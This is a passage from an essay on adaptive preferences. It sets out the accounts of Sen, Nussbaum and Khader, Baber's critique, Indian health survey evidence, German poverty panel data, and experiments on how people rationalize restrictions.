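Elster's and Sen's accounts also differ on what the adjustment is for. In Elster's account, it relieves an unpleasant tension. Qizilbash (2007) argues in *The Adaptation Problem, Evolution and Normative Economics* that Sen's account is distinct partly because Sen appeals to the need of "underdogs" to survive. In *On Ethics and Economics* (1987), Sen called the suppression of suffering a survival strategy. For example, a day labourer who grieved over his wages every morning might not manage to go to work.

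If the labourer adjusts his desires in order to survive, he may be acting sensibly, and Sen need not call him irrational. Sen objects when an official sees that the labourer is cheerful and concludes that he has enough. Sen therefore avoids the difficulty Colburn found in Elster, of distinguishing a suspect way of forming desires from a healthy one. But he needs a way to say what people lack without relying on what they want.

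Qizilbash thinks that adaptation also causes trouble for two later theories. Sen's argument applies directly to the economist Richard Layard's proposal that governments should aim at happiness. The game theorist Ken Binmore, in his account of justice, compares one person's gains with another's by using empathetic preferences, such as preferring to be a landlord with one meal a day rather than a servant with two. He holds that these preferences develop through social evolution. But in an unequal society they may develop among people who have long assumed that servants need little, and then the comparisons will make a small share look fair.

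### Nussbaum's three cases

Nussbaum draws on conversations with poor women in India. One of them, Vasanti, put up with her husband's violence for years as part of a woman's lot, without knowing that it violated her rights. After leaving him, she came to hold firm views on the subject. She now helps other battered women report their cases and pushes the police to act on them.

Jayamma, who worked at a brick kiln, had always defended herself against violence, but she didn't protest when the kiln paid women less than men for heavier work and denied them promotion. At home, her husband spent his earnings on himself while she supported the children and did all the housework. She didn't think either arrangement was wrong, and she spent no time wishing for something else.

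The third case is a desert village near Mahabubnagar, in Andhra Pradesh. The women there were severely malnourished and had no reliable supply of clean water, but they didn't consider themselves malnourished or their conditions unhealthy. Then the government ran a programme to raise their awareness. By the time Nussbaum met them, they were protecting their food from flies, washing more often, and demanding clean water, electricity and a health visitor from the local authorities. When she asked what had changed most, they answered together that they were cleaner now.

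The women in the village had become healthier in their habits and much more discontented. A survey of satisfaction alone might have made the programme look like a failure. But Nussbaum reports that they were pleased with the improvements and wouldn't choose to go back, which is close to what Elster looks for to tell learning from mere habit. The evidence is anecdotal. She met the women after the programme, and they may have been polite when answering a visitor's questions in chorus. Their protests to the local government are harder to explain that way.

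Nussbaum uses these cases to argue against two extreme positions. Subjective welfarism treats all existing preferences as equally good grounds for political decisions. A welfarist would have to say that Jayamma's wages should stay as they are because she accepts them. The other position, which Nussbaum calls platonism without insisting that Plato believed it, treats people's desires as irrelevant to what is good for them. A platonist would not care whether the village women liked the programme's results. Nussbaum wants to be able to criticise preferences while still giving some weight to what people want, especially when writing the basic guarantees of a constitution.

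### Clean water and the wish to fly

A child who stops wishing to fly has also adapted to her limits, and Nussbaum thinks she is better off for it. To explain why the village women's case is different, Nussbaum uses her list of central human capabilities. It has ten entries:

- life of a normal length;
- bodily health, including adequate food;
- bodily integrity, which includes safety from domestic violence;
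- use of the senses, imagination and thought;
- emotional attachment;
- practical reason, or the ability to plan one's own life;
- affiliation with others, on terms of dignity;
- relations with other species;
- play;
- control over one's political and material surroundings, including political participation and fair access to work.

Flying isn't on Nussbaum's list of capabilities, so a child who gives up the wish to fly loses nothing that a just society owes her. The village women lacked bodily health, Vasanti lacked bodily integrity, and Jayamma lacked fair terms of work. Nussbaum uses the list to decide which adaptations are worrying, so she doesn't have to find out how each woman's preferences came about. A woman who accepts violence out of habit and one who accepts it after painful reflection lack the same capability.

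Another possible explanation of the contrast is that adapting is harmless when the thing is impossible and worrying when someone could provide it. Nobody could give the child the power to fly, but a government could supply the village with clean water. Both explanations fit Nussbaum's examples, so we can't tell from them which is right. The explanations lead to different conclusions when something important is impossible. In the settled world, self-government is as far out of reach as flying, but political participation is on Nussbaum's list of central capabilities. If importance is what matters, people there lack a central capability even though nobody can now restore it. But if possibility is what matters, giving up the wish to govern themselves is more like giving up the wish to fly.

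Terlazzo (2014), in *The perfectionism of Nussbaum's adaptive preferences*, complains that Nussbaum never clearly explains what an adaptive preference is. Perfectionism here is the view that political institutions may act on a conception of what makes a life good. Nussbaum offers her list as a basis for politics that people with very different ideas of the good life could accept. Such people might agree that Jayamma is entitled to equal pay, but saying that something is wrong with her for not wanting it seems to need a fuller view of how she ought to live.

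### Khader's definition, clause by clause

Serene Khader accepts that diagnosing adaptive preferences requires some idea of a good life, but she tries to use a very modest one. The village women's willingness to carry on with their old food and water can serve as a test case for the three clauses of her definition.

Malnutrition and dirty water are inconsistent with basic flourishing because they damage health, which people in nearly every culture agree is part of a good life. Robeyns says Khader concentrates on *basic* flourishing because of this wide agreement. This standard doesn't require anyone to decide whether the women should also value politics or poetry.

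The women's preference meets the clause "formed under bad conditions" because, when they formed it, the village had no reliable clean water and they knew no other way to live. The clause doesn't require that these conditions caused the preference. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Khader avoids that claim because she doesn't want to portray people as mere victims of their circumstances.

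Khader words the clause about change under better conditions in two ways. In one version, people might be persuaded to change the preference after examining it and experiencing better conditions. In the other, they would not have formed it under better conditions. The village women fit the first version well, since they changed their minds after the programme. We can only infer that they fit the second, but it is fairly safe to assume that they would never have accepted dirty water if they had grown up with clean water.

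The last clause keeps the definition from covering every unhealthy choice. A nun who grew up in comfort and fasts until she is weak may harm her health, but better conditions would not change her mind because she has already had them. The clause does less to exclude people who are choosing the best of bad options. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes Khader's example of a woman who risks catching HIV by having unprotected sex with her husband, because refusing would anger him and she could lose his financial support and her physical safety. She too would act differently under better conditions, yet she may value her health as much as anyone.

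Khader uses the example to show how outsiders mistake a trade-off for a lack of self-respect. The woman gives up one part of her flourishing to protect another, and an observer who thinks of flourishing as a single quantity will miss this. In her review, Ann Cudd finds the example odd, since the woman may simply prefer a later death from HIV to an earlier one from hunger or assault. More importantly, she asks why Khader says that such a rational choice can still express an adaptive preference. If the woman's conditions are all that need to change, nothing is wrong with her preferences. Cudd seems right, and the definition would be clearer if it applied to how the woman ranks all the options, including those she can't have. If she would rank safe sex with a peaceful husband first, she has not adapted in the relevant sense.

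Khader also denies that people with adaptive preferences generally fail to care about their own good. She attributes that view to Sen and Nussbaum, among others, and argues that the failure is selective. Jayamma, for example, put up with unfair wages but not with violence. But Jayamma is Nussbaum's own example, so Cudd has some reason to doubt that these authors overlooked this selectivity.

### A suspicion to discuss

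Because outsiders make such mistakes, Khader wants them to treat the idea that a preference is adaptive as a suspicion and examine it with the people concerned. She calls her method deliberative perfectionism. Robeyns describes how it would work in a development project. A practitioner who suspects that a group has adapted first talks with them to try to understand how the preference affects their basic flourishing. If she still has good reason to suspect this, she discusses it with them openly, and they look for a strategy for change together.

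Suppose a charity worker finds that women in a village turn down small business loans. She suspects that they have learned not to want money of their own. When she asks, they may tell her that husbands take the earnings, or that women who earn more get beaten more. Khader mentions both dangers when she criticises microcredit, and she denies that extra income empowers a woman unless it improves her life. The worker would then know that the women want money but refuse the loans because of these dangers. She might help them open accounts their husbands can't access. Cudd would add that the project should also reduce the violence, since otherwise violent men decide whether women may earn.

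The conversation may also show that nothing is missing. Khader's list of mistakes includes confusing difference with deprivation, where an outsider fails to recognise an unfamiliar way of living well. The charity worker might assume that a woman with no friends outside her family is lonely, then learn that the woman's forty relatives give her plenty of company. Khader keeps her initial idea of flourishing vague so that such conversations can add the detail.

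Khader also refuses to describe people with adaptive preferences as lacking autonomy, partly because outsiders might then encourage them to abandon their own values. In Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Cudd objects that although it may be wrong to urge people to give up their culture, that doesn't show their preferences are autonomous. She adds that if autonomy isn't the problem, people can't improve their situation by learning to think more independently, and must wait for outside help.

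### Who decides what flourishing is?

Nussbaum reports that critics often call feminists totalitarian and antidemocratic for questioning women's satisfaction, and ask what right they have to tell other women what to want. The charge has force because someone who thinks a woman has adapted to deprivation can take either answer from her as evidence. If she agrees that she is deprived, she confirms the diagnosis, and if she disagrees, her disagreement can be treated as a symptom. Qizilbash raises a related worry in *Well-being, preference formation and the danger of paternalism* (2009) about philosophers who respond to adaptation by setting stricter requirements for the desires that count towards well-being. The stricter the requirements, the easier it becomes to justify policies that override what people actually want.

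Still, even if a woman is worse off than she believes, it doesn't follow that anyone may force her to live differently. A doctor can be right that a patient should stop smoking without having any right to take his cigarettes. Justifying coercion requires the further premise that people may override a person's wishes for her own good, and none of these authors relies on it as a general rule. But even when a government only offers people capabilities that nobody has asked for, it has less money to spend on what they did ask for.

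Sen would leave the decision to public reasoning. In his 2004 article *Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason*, he does not object to lists of capabilities, but he rejects a single fixed list that theorists draw up without public discussion. He means more than a poll of existing wants, because people in a discussion have to give reasons, and they hear how others live. Nussbaum quotes Lila Datania, an Indian vegetable seller who made videos with other working women. Datania found that when poor women saw others like themselves employed as health workers, they concluded that they could learn to do it too.

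But adaptation can affect the discussion as well. Robeyns points out that a group brought up to expect little may leave important capabilities off its list because it thinks they are unattainable. Before the programme, the women near Mahabubnagar might have left clean water off such a list. Sen can reply that a good discussion would have included people from villages that had clean water. Someone has to invite those people, though, and a woman who is afraid of her husband may say little with him in the room. Public reasoning lets people challenge the influence of outsiders, which is a gain, but it doesn't remove that influence.

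Nussbaum replies that governments should aim at capability and leave functioning to the individual. If the law protects women who leave violent husbands, Vasanti can leave, but nobody makes her. Nussbaum admits that this avoids paternalism only "to some extent", because the idea of choice behind her list involves a habit of critical reasoning that many people don't practise. Teaching them this habit may change what they want before they can decline.

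The reply also runs into trouble when someone has learned not to claim things for herself. She may leave a new capability unused, and Robeyns warns that a capability theorist will then take this for a free choice and respect it. If Vasanti believes that a wife must put up with beatings, she may stay even if a law lets her leave. A government can try to change her belief, but then it does more than offer her an option. It can't fully respect the choices people make now and also correct for the effect of deprivation on those choices.

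Nussbaum also gives a more political answer. Tradition and intimidation can weaken people's attachment to liberty, so a government that never questions existing preferences may serve democracy less well than one that protects basic liberties whatever people currently prefer. She notes that Mill, Kant and Rawls all thought unjust or unreflective customs could distort what people want, and none of them was a totalitarian. This argument defends constitutional rights well, but it gives less support to the more disputable entries on her list, such as play or relations with other species. For those, she relies partly on the claim that people would want them if they were well informed, which gives desire a limited role in justifying the list.

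Khader argues in her defence that her idea of flourishing is too minimal to belong to any one culture, and that outsiders should decide a project's aims and means together with the people it affects. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, this answers most of the worries about coercion and disrespect as long as people prefer to flourish. Khader admits that some don't, and that they are the hard cases for her theory. Cudd suggests arguing that a woman who goes along with oppression helps keep it in place for others, which may justify interfering with her for the sake of other women rather than for her own good.

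Her definition provides a different way to dispel the suspicion when better conditions are available. If a woman has lived under those conditions, has thought the matter over with others and still wants what she wanted before, her preference isn't adaptive. Nobody can run this test when an option is foreclosed. A charity can bring clean water to a village and see whether the women would give it up, but people in the settled world can't try governing themselves to see whether they would come to want it.

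## Do deprived people really come to want less?

Sen's argument holds only if at least some deprived people have adjusted to what they lack, which is an empirical question. Much of his evidence concerns health, because doctors can check what people say about it. In *Health*, an editorial for the *British Medical Journal*, Sen (2002) contrasted a patient's "internal" view of her health with a doctor's "external" view. The two often conflict, and he warned that self-reported illness can be very misleading.

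### Widows near Calcutta

One of Sen's examples comes from a health survey in Singur, near Calcutta, the year after the Bengal famine. In *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944* (Lal and Seal, 1949), widows reported far less ill health than widowers. Sen doubted that the widows were healthier and thought it more likely that they had learned to expect little.

Widows and widowers differ in more than sex, which complicates the comparison. Jensen (2005), in *Caste, Culture, and the Status and Well-Being of Widows in India*, notes that Indian husbands are on average six years older than their wives and that widowed men remarry far more often. One estimate he cites puts remarriage at 63 per cent for men and 34 per cent for women. If something similar was true in 1944, the men who were still widowers may have been older than the widows, or too sick or poor to find another wife,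 so some of the gap in reported health at Singur could reflect a real difference in health.

Jensen also measured people's bodies, so that he didn't have to rely on what they said. In 2002 he surveyed 1,477 rural households that each included someone aged fifty or over, and calculated body mass index, which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. In the higher castes, which restrict widows most, the index averaged 19.4 for widows and 20.6 for women who were not widows. He found no such gap in the lowest castes or the tribal groups. But he couldn't tell whether widows consumed less by choice or because their relatives gave them less. Custom often requires widows to give up meat, eggs, onions and garlic, and body mass index can't distinguish those who believe in such rules from those who follow them resentfully.

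By 2004 the pattern among older people had reversed. In that year's National Sample Survey, a large government survey of Indian households, older widows reported 13 per cent more illness than older widowers. Widows may have become more willing to say that they were ill. The Guild for Service, an Indian organisation that has worked with widows for five decades, reports a similar change in attitudes. It says that when it began, many widows had reconciled themselves to humiliation and believed they were being punished for past sins. This is campaigners' testimony, not a measurement. It also describes a belief about what widows deserve more than a loss of desire, since going without would not be a punishment if they no longer minded it.

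### Kerala and Bihar

Sen's other example compares Indian states. Kerala has the highest literacy and the longest lives, yet its people report by far the most illness. Bihar has short lives and poor schools and clinics, yet its people report the least. Sen infers that people in Bihar are less able to recognise illness because they take treatable conditions for a natural state (quoted in Srinivasan, Muraleedharan and Pratap 2017, *Morbidity in India since 1944*). He adds that Americans report even more illness than people in Kerala, disease by disease.

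People in Kerala have continued to report more illness than Indians as a whole. According to *Morbidity transition at the national and sub-national level and their determinants* (2024), 112 people in every thousand in Kerala reported an illness in 1995, compared with 56 in all of India. By 2018 the figures were 294 and 79.

Part of the difference is probably real, because a state where people live long has more old people. Srinivasan and colleagues describe an analysis of Kerala's 1995–96 survey in which the odds of illness were about four times as high for people over sixty as for younger adults. The same analysis found that the richest households were 41 per cent more likely to report illness than the poorest, and its author suspected this was because people who can get to a doctor learn of more illnesses. *Does Reporting Heterogeneity Bias the Measurement of Health Disparities?* also mentions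 surveys in developing countries in which the rich reported worse health than the poor, although rich families lost fewer infants.

If Sen's explanation held generally, poorly educated Indians should report less illness than educated ones, or at least no more. Subramanian, Subramanyam and colleagues found the opposite in three national surveys from the 1990s and 2004 (*Are Self-Reports of Health and Morbidities in Developing Countries Misleading?*, 2009). According to a summary by Srinivasan and colleagues, people with no schooling were about 2.5 times as likely as those with post-secondary education to say they had been sick in the previous fifteen days. In their own test on the 2014 survey, Srinivasan and colleagues found that people of lower social and economic status again reported more illness.

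These results count against the idea that deprivation stops people from reporting their problems altogether, but they are compatible with a good deal of under-reporting. Suppose 40 of every 100 poor villagers are ill and only half of them recognise it, while 15 of every 100 rich townspeople are ill and all of them recognise it. A survey would record 20 sick villagers and 15 sick townspeople. The poor would still report more illness, as Subramanian and colleagues found, but the survey would show a gap of 5 per 100 when the real gap is 25.

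Detecting this requires a second source of information about the same people. Onur and Velamuri (2018), in *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India*, compared Indians' self-reports of hypertension and lung disease with diagnostic tests and found that the self-reports substantially understated both. Chen and Mahal (2010), in *Measuring the health of the Indian elderly*, compared older people's ratings of their own health with more objective indicators of disability and illness, to look for differences in how people use the answer scale. If two women have the same disabilities and diseases but one calls her health good and the other calls it poor, they differ in how they judge or report it. Chen and Mahal found that the region a woman lived in generally had a significant effect on how she perceived her health, which supports Sen's suspicion about comparing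 states.

None of this shows that anyone wants less. A man with undetected high blood pressure hasn't stopped caring about his heart, and he would presumably want treatment if he knew about it. Sen's health data are good evidence for his main concern, that officials shouldn't allocate clinics by counting complaints, but they are rather weak evidence that hardship changes people's desires.

### Falling into poverty in Germany

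A panel study, which questions the same people year after year, can show whether they become more satisfied as hardship continues. Clark, D'Ambrosio and Ghislandi (2014), in *Adaptation to Poverty in Long-Run Panel Data*, used a German panel covering almost 54,000 people between 1985 and 2012. Participants rated their life satisfaction from 0 to 10 each year. Clark and colleagues counted people as poor if their household income, adjusted for household size, was below 60 per cent of the national median.

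The study compared each person's answers in poverty with the same person's answers at other times, so that people who are always cheerful would not distort the result. Being just below the poverty line lowered satisfaction by about 0.14 points, roughly as much as marriage raises it. Being at half the poverty line lowered it by 0.35 points, about as much as a separation does.

To look for adaptation, they examined 8,115 spells of poverty whose start they could observe. The loss stayed at around 0.2 to 0.3 points whether a person had become poor within the past year or four years earlier, whereas it should have shrunk over time if people adapted. Only women who had been poor for at least five years showed a partial recovery. It came from those who were sixty or older when they became poor, and Clark and colleagues suggest that some of them may have been recovering from the death of a husband.

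Several other things could have hidden a recovery. People might have got used to being poor while also getting poorer, but allowing for the depth of their poverty made no difference. The result might also have only reflected unemployment, which earlier research had found people don't get used to. But fewer than a tenth of the spells of poverty began with a job loss, and satisfaction recovered more in those spells than in the others. The people who adapt best may also escape poverty soonest, which is harder to rule out. Clark and colleagues still found no recovery when they dropped the shorter spells, but nobody can know how those who escaped would have felt if they had stayed poor.

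This counts against Sen's expectation that people in lasting hardship would report being satisfied. The same German panel had shown people adapting completely to changes in income within four years, so it can detect adaptation. Clark and colleagues conclude that the panel's candidates for the "happy slave" were not so happy.

Their method, however, leaves out the people Sen worried about most. They could compare satisfaction before and after only for people they saw become poor, so they excluded anyone who was already poor on joining the panel and stayed poor. Their subjects resemble the river village, which lost its clinic, more than the hill village, which never had one. German poverty is also relative, and few spells lasted long. Of about 4,600 cases in which a woman became poor, fewer than 300 lasted five years. Someone who has been hungry since childhood in a poor country could have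 adjusted in a way that these Germans did not. A panel that first surveyed her as an adult would have no earlier answers to compare with her current ones.

### Making the best of bad options

People who seem resigned may still prefer what they can't have. In *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, Baber (2017) accepts that adaptive preferences exist but thinks philosophers see them far too often. She distinguishes preferences from felt desires. She thinks critics like Nussbaum use "desire" to mean a craving or an urge, whereas a preference is a disposition to choose one thing over another, given adequate information. Baber is a dieter who has trained herself not to crave cheese, but she would still choose it over tofu if it didn't make her gain weight.

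She reads Jayamma, the brick-kiln worker who never protested about her pay, in the same way. Baber gives her this ranking, from best to worst:

1. a better job and no frustration;
2. her present job and no frustration;
3. her present job and constant frustration.

Jayamma can't get a better job, so she chooses to do her present one without the frustration. She looks at how other women like her fare, concludes that protest would achieve nothing, and saves her energy. On this account, the women in the desert village near Mahabubnagar didn't need new preferences either, but they did need to know what they could ask for.

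If Baber is right, a utilitarian can answer Sen and Elster quite easily. Jayamma is badly off because she would prefer a better job and doesn't have one, so the utilitarian has good reason to provide it. Her calm means only that she suffers less in the meantime.

Baber fairly complains that Nussbaum is speculating about what goes on in Jayamma's head, but Baber is speculating too when she writes that Jayamma would eagerly take a better job. Some of her disagreement with Elster is about words. Both agree that the fox jumps for the grapes when they come back within reach. Elster takes this as a sign that the fox's preference had adapted, because it changed back with his options, while Baber takes it as a sign that he preferred grapes all along and had deceived himself.

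They might disagree if the kiln offered Jayamma equal pay and she turned it down, then accepted a year later after watching other women take it. It would be strange to insist that she had preferred equal pay all along. Baber could reply that Jayamma lacked information until she saw the others, and sometimes that would be true. But if Baber gave that reply in every case, no behaviour could count as evidence of adaptation.

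Sen's work on families leaves room for both readings. In *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, Sen (1987) treats a household as a bargain in which husband and wife both gain by cooperating but have to divide the gains. A wife gets a worse deal if she would be in serious trouble should the marriage end, if she attaches little value to her own well-being, or if the family thinks she contributes little. Only the low value she places on her own well-being is plausibly an adaptation. Baber would call the fear of destitution a good reason to settle for the least bad option. Either could lead a woman to take the smallest helping, so an observer may not be able to tell them apart.

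Population figures show the results of such bargains even when no one complains. Sen reports that Kerala had 103 women for every 100 men, while Punjab and Haryana, where women did little paid work outside the home, had 87 or 88. He calculates that India would have had about 30 million more women if its ratio had matched Africa's. He warns that it can be a serious error to infer from an absence of protest that there is no inequality. Inferring that the women had accepted the inequality would be just as wrong. Paid work could improve a woman's position by making it easier for her to leave, by raising her standing with her family, or by changing what she thinks she is owed, and we can't tell from the regional pattern which of these mattered.

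The philosopher Uma Narayan describes the Sufi Pirzadi women of India, who live in relative seclusion at home, veil in public, and talk openly about the bargain this involves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, which reports her account, they recognise that seclusion severely limits their education and movement and makes them depend on men. They also value its benefits, including a reputation for modesty and a higher standing than other Muslim women. Narayan objects to treating such women as "compliant dupes of patriarchy".

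Her account is good evidence against sour grapes in this case. A woman who had responded to confinement as the fox did to the grapes would call travel and schooling worthless, but these women count them as losses. Some of their preferences may still be adaptive. They may prize the standing that comes with the veil partly because their community gives women few other ways to earn respect. It would help to know how many would keep the veil if unveiled women could have the same standing. Some surely would, for religious reasons among others.

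Both readings are also possible when people have much better options. An eighteen-year-old in Britain whose parents left school early might turn down a university place to become an electrician. A teacher may suspect that she has lowered her aspirations because people like her don't go to university. She may reply that she'd like to earn money, avoid debt and stay near her friends, and that an electrician's life is a good one. The teacher could ask whether she would still refuse if the course were free and half her friends were going. If she would go, the cost and the prospect of leaving her friends were holding her back, and her opinion of study itself may never have changed. If she would still refuse, her answer alone wouldn't show whether she simply likes the trade or decided so long ago that university was for other people that a better offer no longer tempts her.

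### What a survey picks up

Suppose a woman rated her life 4 out of 10 just after her village lost its clinic and rates it 7 five years later, though the clinic is still closed. If nothing else in her life has improved, there are four possible explanations. She may want a clinic less. She may feel better but want one as much as ever, like the cheerful colostomy patients who would still give up months of life for a healthy bowel. She may be using the scale differently, so that 7 now means what 4 used to mean. Or she may be as unhappy as before but not say so, perhaps because her husband is listening or the last interviewer did nothing to help.

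A researcher can separate these possibilities by asking for more than a rating. She can check the woman's mood at random moments of the day. She can describe an imaginary stranger, such as a farmer with a bad cough who can't afford a doctor, and have the woman rate his life on the same scale each time. She can let the woman answer in private. She can also ask what the woman would give up to have the clinic back.

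| What has changed | Mood during the day | Rating of the stranger | Private answers | What she would give up for a clinic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her desire for a clinic | May improve | Same | Match her public ones | Less than before |
| Her feelings | Improves | Same | Match her public ones | As much as before |
| Her use of the scale | Same | Rises | Match her public ones | As much as before |
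| Her willingness to speak | Same | Same | More unhappy than her public ones | As much as before, if she answers in private |

Each of these measures can mislead. The stranger is useful only if she judges his life by the standard she applies to her own. A poor woman can't offer much money, however badly she wants something, so it is better to let her choose between two things that would cost her the same, such as a clinic and a paved road. Several changes may also happen together, which makes their effects hard to separate. People can also find the questions strange. Sen mentions the observation that a typical Indian village woman, if asked about her personal welfare, might find the question unintelligible or answer about her whole family's welfare.

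The best design would combine these measures with a real change in what people can have. Researchers would interview people in many villages before any clinic closed and for some years afterwards. They would then divide the villages at random into three groups. In the first, they would explain what a clinic could do and how to petition for one. In the second, they would reopen the clinic, and in the third, they would do nothing until the study ended.

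If the explanation is enough to make people petition, they had lacked information, as Baber says of the women near Mahabubnagar. If they ignore the explanation but queue at the clinic on the morning it opens, they probably wanted it all along and saw no point in asking. The best evidence that their preferences had changed would be that they stayed away at first, despite knowing what the clinic offered and being able to get there easily, and came to value it only after using it for a while. Even then, they might have learned something from using the clinic that no explanation could have taught them. Elster's test would require the researchers to close the clinic again and see whether the old indifference returned, which would be unethical.

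Researchers cannot run such an experiment on an option that is already closed. With options that matter much less, however, they can record what people want, close one option for a random half of them, and ask again.

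## What do experiments show when an option is closed for good?

In *Decisions and Revisions*, Gilbert and Ebert (2002) had photography students pick their two favourite prints, keep one and give up the other. They told some students that the choice was final, and others that they could still swap the prints several days later. The students who could swap liked the print they had kept less than the other students did. Students expected the chance to swap to make no difference to how much they liked their prints, and in a further experiment most participants wanted to have that chance.

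The students who could no longer swap their print for the second one were happier with the print they had than the students who could. Elster thought that raising one's opinion of what one has was more typical of character planning than of sour grapes, but nothing suggests that these students planned the change.

Still, wanting the chance to swap isn't obviously a mistake. Someone may accept being a little less pleased with her print so that she can correct a bad choice.

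### Certain laws and uncertain laws

Closing an option can also make people want it more, which psychologists call reactance. In an early experiment by Jack Brehm and colleagues, people who learned that they couldn't choose a particular record as a gift rated that record as much more desirable. This is the opposite of what research on sour grapes predicts, which is that people will think less of what they can't have.

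In *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012) proposed that people's response to a restriction depends on how absolute it is. People rationalize a restriction that is sure to take effect, coming to see it as better because it is certain or already in place, but they react against one that might still fail. Laurin and colleagues point out that the restriction in Brehm's experiment was not absolute, because the subjects could have bought the record in a shop.

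In their first experiment, 76 undergraduates read that experts thought lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. One group read nothing more. A second group read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely come into effect. A third read that it would come into effect if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they supported lower limits and how much the change would annoy them. Compared with students who had read nothing about a law, those who thought it was certain were more favourable to lower limits, and those who thought it might fail were less favourable. Both differences came from students who drove often, and the wording had no detectable effect on those who rarely drove.

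Perhaps the students reasonably inferred that a law was good because no one opposed it, whereas mentioning a vote suggested that some people objected. To test this, Laurin and colleagues gave 258 residents of the United States a text about the dangers of using a phone while driving. The text mentioned either no ban, a ban that was certain to take effect, or a ban that officials might still reject, with a chance of rejection that was either "quite small" or "reasonable". In each group, half the participants read about the United States and half about India. An Indian ban would not restrict the participants, but if they were merely inferring that an unopposed ban must be sensible, they should infer the same about a ban in India.

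Participants rated how important it was to them to use a phone while driving, and how much it would bother them if they couldn't. Compared with participants who read the same about India, those who read that an American ban was certain valued this freedom less, while those who read that the ban might still fail valued it more. The increase was about the same whether the chance of failure was small or reasonable. When the text didn't mention a ban, the country made no difference. These figures suggest that people switched from valuing the freedom more to valuing it less somewhere between a nearly certain ban and a certain one.

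This second experiment is the closest laboratory match to sour grapes, because people rated the freedom they stood to lose, but its evidence is thin. It had about 32 people in each of its eight groups, and the first experiment had about 25 in each of its three. If the wording of the speed-limit text had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least as large as the one for the certain law about 4 per cent of the time, and 6 per cent for the uncertain law. Psychologists conventionally look for less than 5 per cent, so a few different answers could have moved either result across that threshold. The comparison with India is also imperfect, since Americans may learn more about what their neighbours think from an American law than from an Indian one.

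Laurin and colleagues define an absolute restriction as complete, certain and permanent, but they told participants only that the law was sure to come into effect. A later government could still repeal it. Participants gave their answers after reading a short text, without having lived under the law. The researchers doubted that certainty always leads people to rationalize a restriction. They suggest that if the American government announced that the state would arrange all marriages from now on, people might find the change too sudden or abhorrent to rationalize.

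### Better odds, better opinions

Ten years earlier, *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo* (Kay, Jimenez and Jost, 2002) looked at outcomes that were more or less likely rather than certain. Researchers already knew that people tend to think well of events they expect, but people might expect those events because they want them. To test whether expecting an event also makes people want it, the researchers set the odds themselves.

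In the week before the American presidential election of November 2000, researchers gave a short questionnaire to 288 people at an airport, a shopping mall and Stanford University. Each of its five versions attributed a different forecast to experts, ranging from a victory for Al Gore by 51 per cent to 43 to a victory for George W. Bush by the same margin. People then rated how desirable each man's presidency would be. Republicans rated each candidate more highly the more likely he seemed to win. Democrats rated Gore lower as his chances fell and Bush higher as his chances rose, but the trend for Bush was weaker and fell just short of statistical significance. The forecasts made no clear difference to the ratings of people who supported neither party.

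People can also learn what other voters think from a forecast of votes, so some partisans may have been following the majority. Kay and colleagues removed that clue in their second experiment by telling 203 Stanford students that the university's trustees put the chance of a change in tuition fees at 20, 50 or 80 per cent. Some students read about a rise and some about a cut, and the change was either very large or small. Students minded a very large rise less when it was more likely, and they liked a very large cut less when it was less likely. When the change was small, the odds didn't affect their ratings.

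These shifts brought people's ratings of the options closer together, but on average they never reversed the preference from *g* ≻ *b* to *b* ≻ *g*, in the notation of the fable. Students always rated cuts as more desirable than rises, and party loyalty affected people's ratings of Bush and Gore far more than the forecasts did.

The tuition result is also hard to reconcile with the later experiments. On the 2012 account, a rise with an 80 per cent chance should provoke reactance because it is still uncertain, yet students minded it less than a rise with a 20 per cent chance. Higher fees may cost students money without taking away anything they think of as a freedom. Or both rises may have provoked some reactance, which nobody could detect because every student read about some change in fees. Neither explanation has been tested directly, so it remains unclear how likely a loss must be before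 people begin to accept it.

### When the change arrives

In *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018), Laurin went on to study real changes that people expected, comparing attitudes just before and just after they took effect. Her first case was San Francisco's ban on selling plastic water bottles. According to Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable*, she surveyed 29 residents the day before the ban took effect and 50 in the following week. The later group had a better opinion of the ban, but the samples were small and made up of different people, so this was hardly more than a pilot.

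Her second case was a law against smoking in parks and on restaurant patios in Ontario. Smokers first reported how much of their smoking they did in various places. Laurin then asked 127 of them again two days before the law took effect, and 121 two days after. Those asked before gave much the same answers as the first time, but those asked afterwards said they had done less of their smoking in the newly forbidden places than they had originally reported. They seem to have adjusted their memories so that the law took less away from them. This differs from wanting a cigarette on the patio less, though both would make the loss easier to bear. Some may also have been reluctant to admit to smoking where it had just become illegal, even though it was legal at the time they were describing.

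The third case was Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017. Laurin surveyed 621 Americans in early December, again shortly before the inauguration, and once more in the three days after it. She had registered her analysis plan in advance, which prevents a researcher from choosing whichever analysis gives the best result. After the inauguration, nearly twice as many people had become more positive about Trump's presidency as had become more negative. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* reports the same pattern among people who had wanted another candidate, people who thought he had performed badly at the ceremony, and people who said they had learned nothing new about him. The shift in this last group counts against the idea that people had simply found him better than they feared.

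Few Americans can have doubted in December that Trump would take office, so certainty alone doesn't explain a further shift in January. Laurin's explanation is that the presidency had come to feel more real. But none of the changes studied closed an option for good. Americans could vote Trump out after four years, smokers could smoke elsewhere, and San Franciscans could buy bottled water in the next town.

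Public opinion has responded less consistently to other changes. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* notes that American support for abortion rights rose in the year after *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 Supreme Court decision that protected them, while the court's decision on same-sex marriage moved attitudes less. In Switzerland, smoking bans gained acceptance over time where the rules were strict and had less support where they were lax, according to research cited in *Turning Restriction Into Change* (Uhl-Haedicke, Klackl and colleagues, 2019). The Swiss may have rationalized the stricter bans, but they may also have discovered that they liked eating in clean air, which Elster would call learning.

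People may also think better of an arrangement because they can't get out of it. Laurin, Steven Shepherd and Aaron Kay argued in a 2010 article that people defend a system more when their opportunities to leave it are restricted. But people who defend a system may still want to leave it. A citizen who can't emigrate may insist that her country is fair and yet apply for a visa the day the border opens. Laurin's research group, the UBC Magic Lab, adds in *Rationalization* that people find it harder to rationalize when they can catch themselves doing it, as we would expect from Colburn's account of covert influence.

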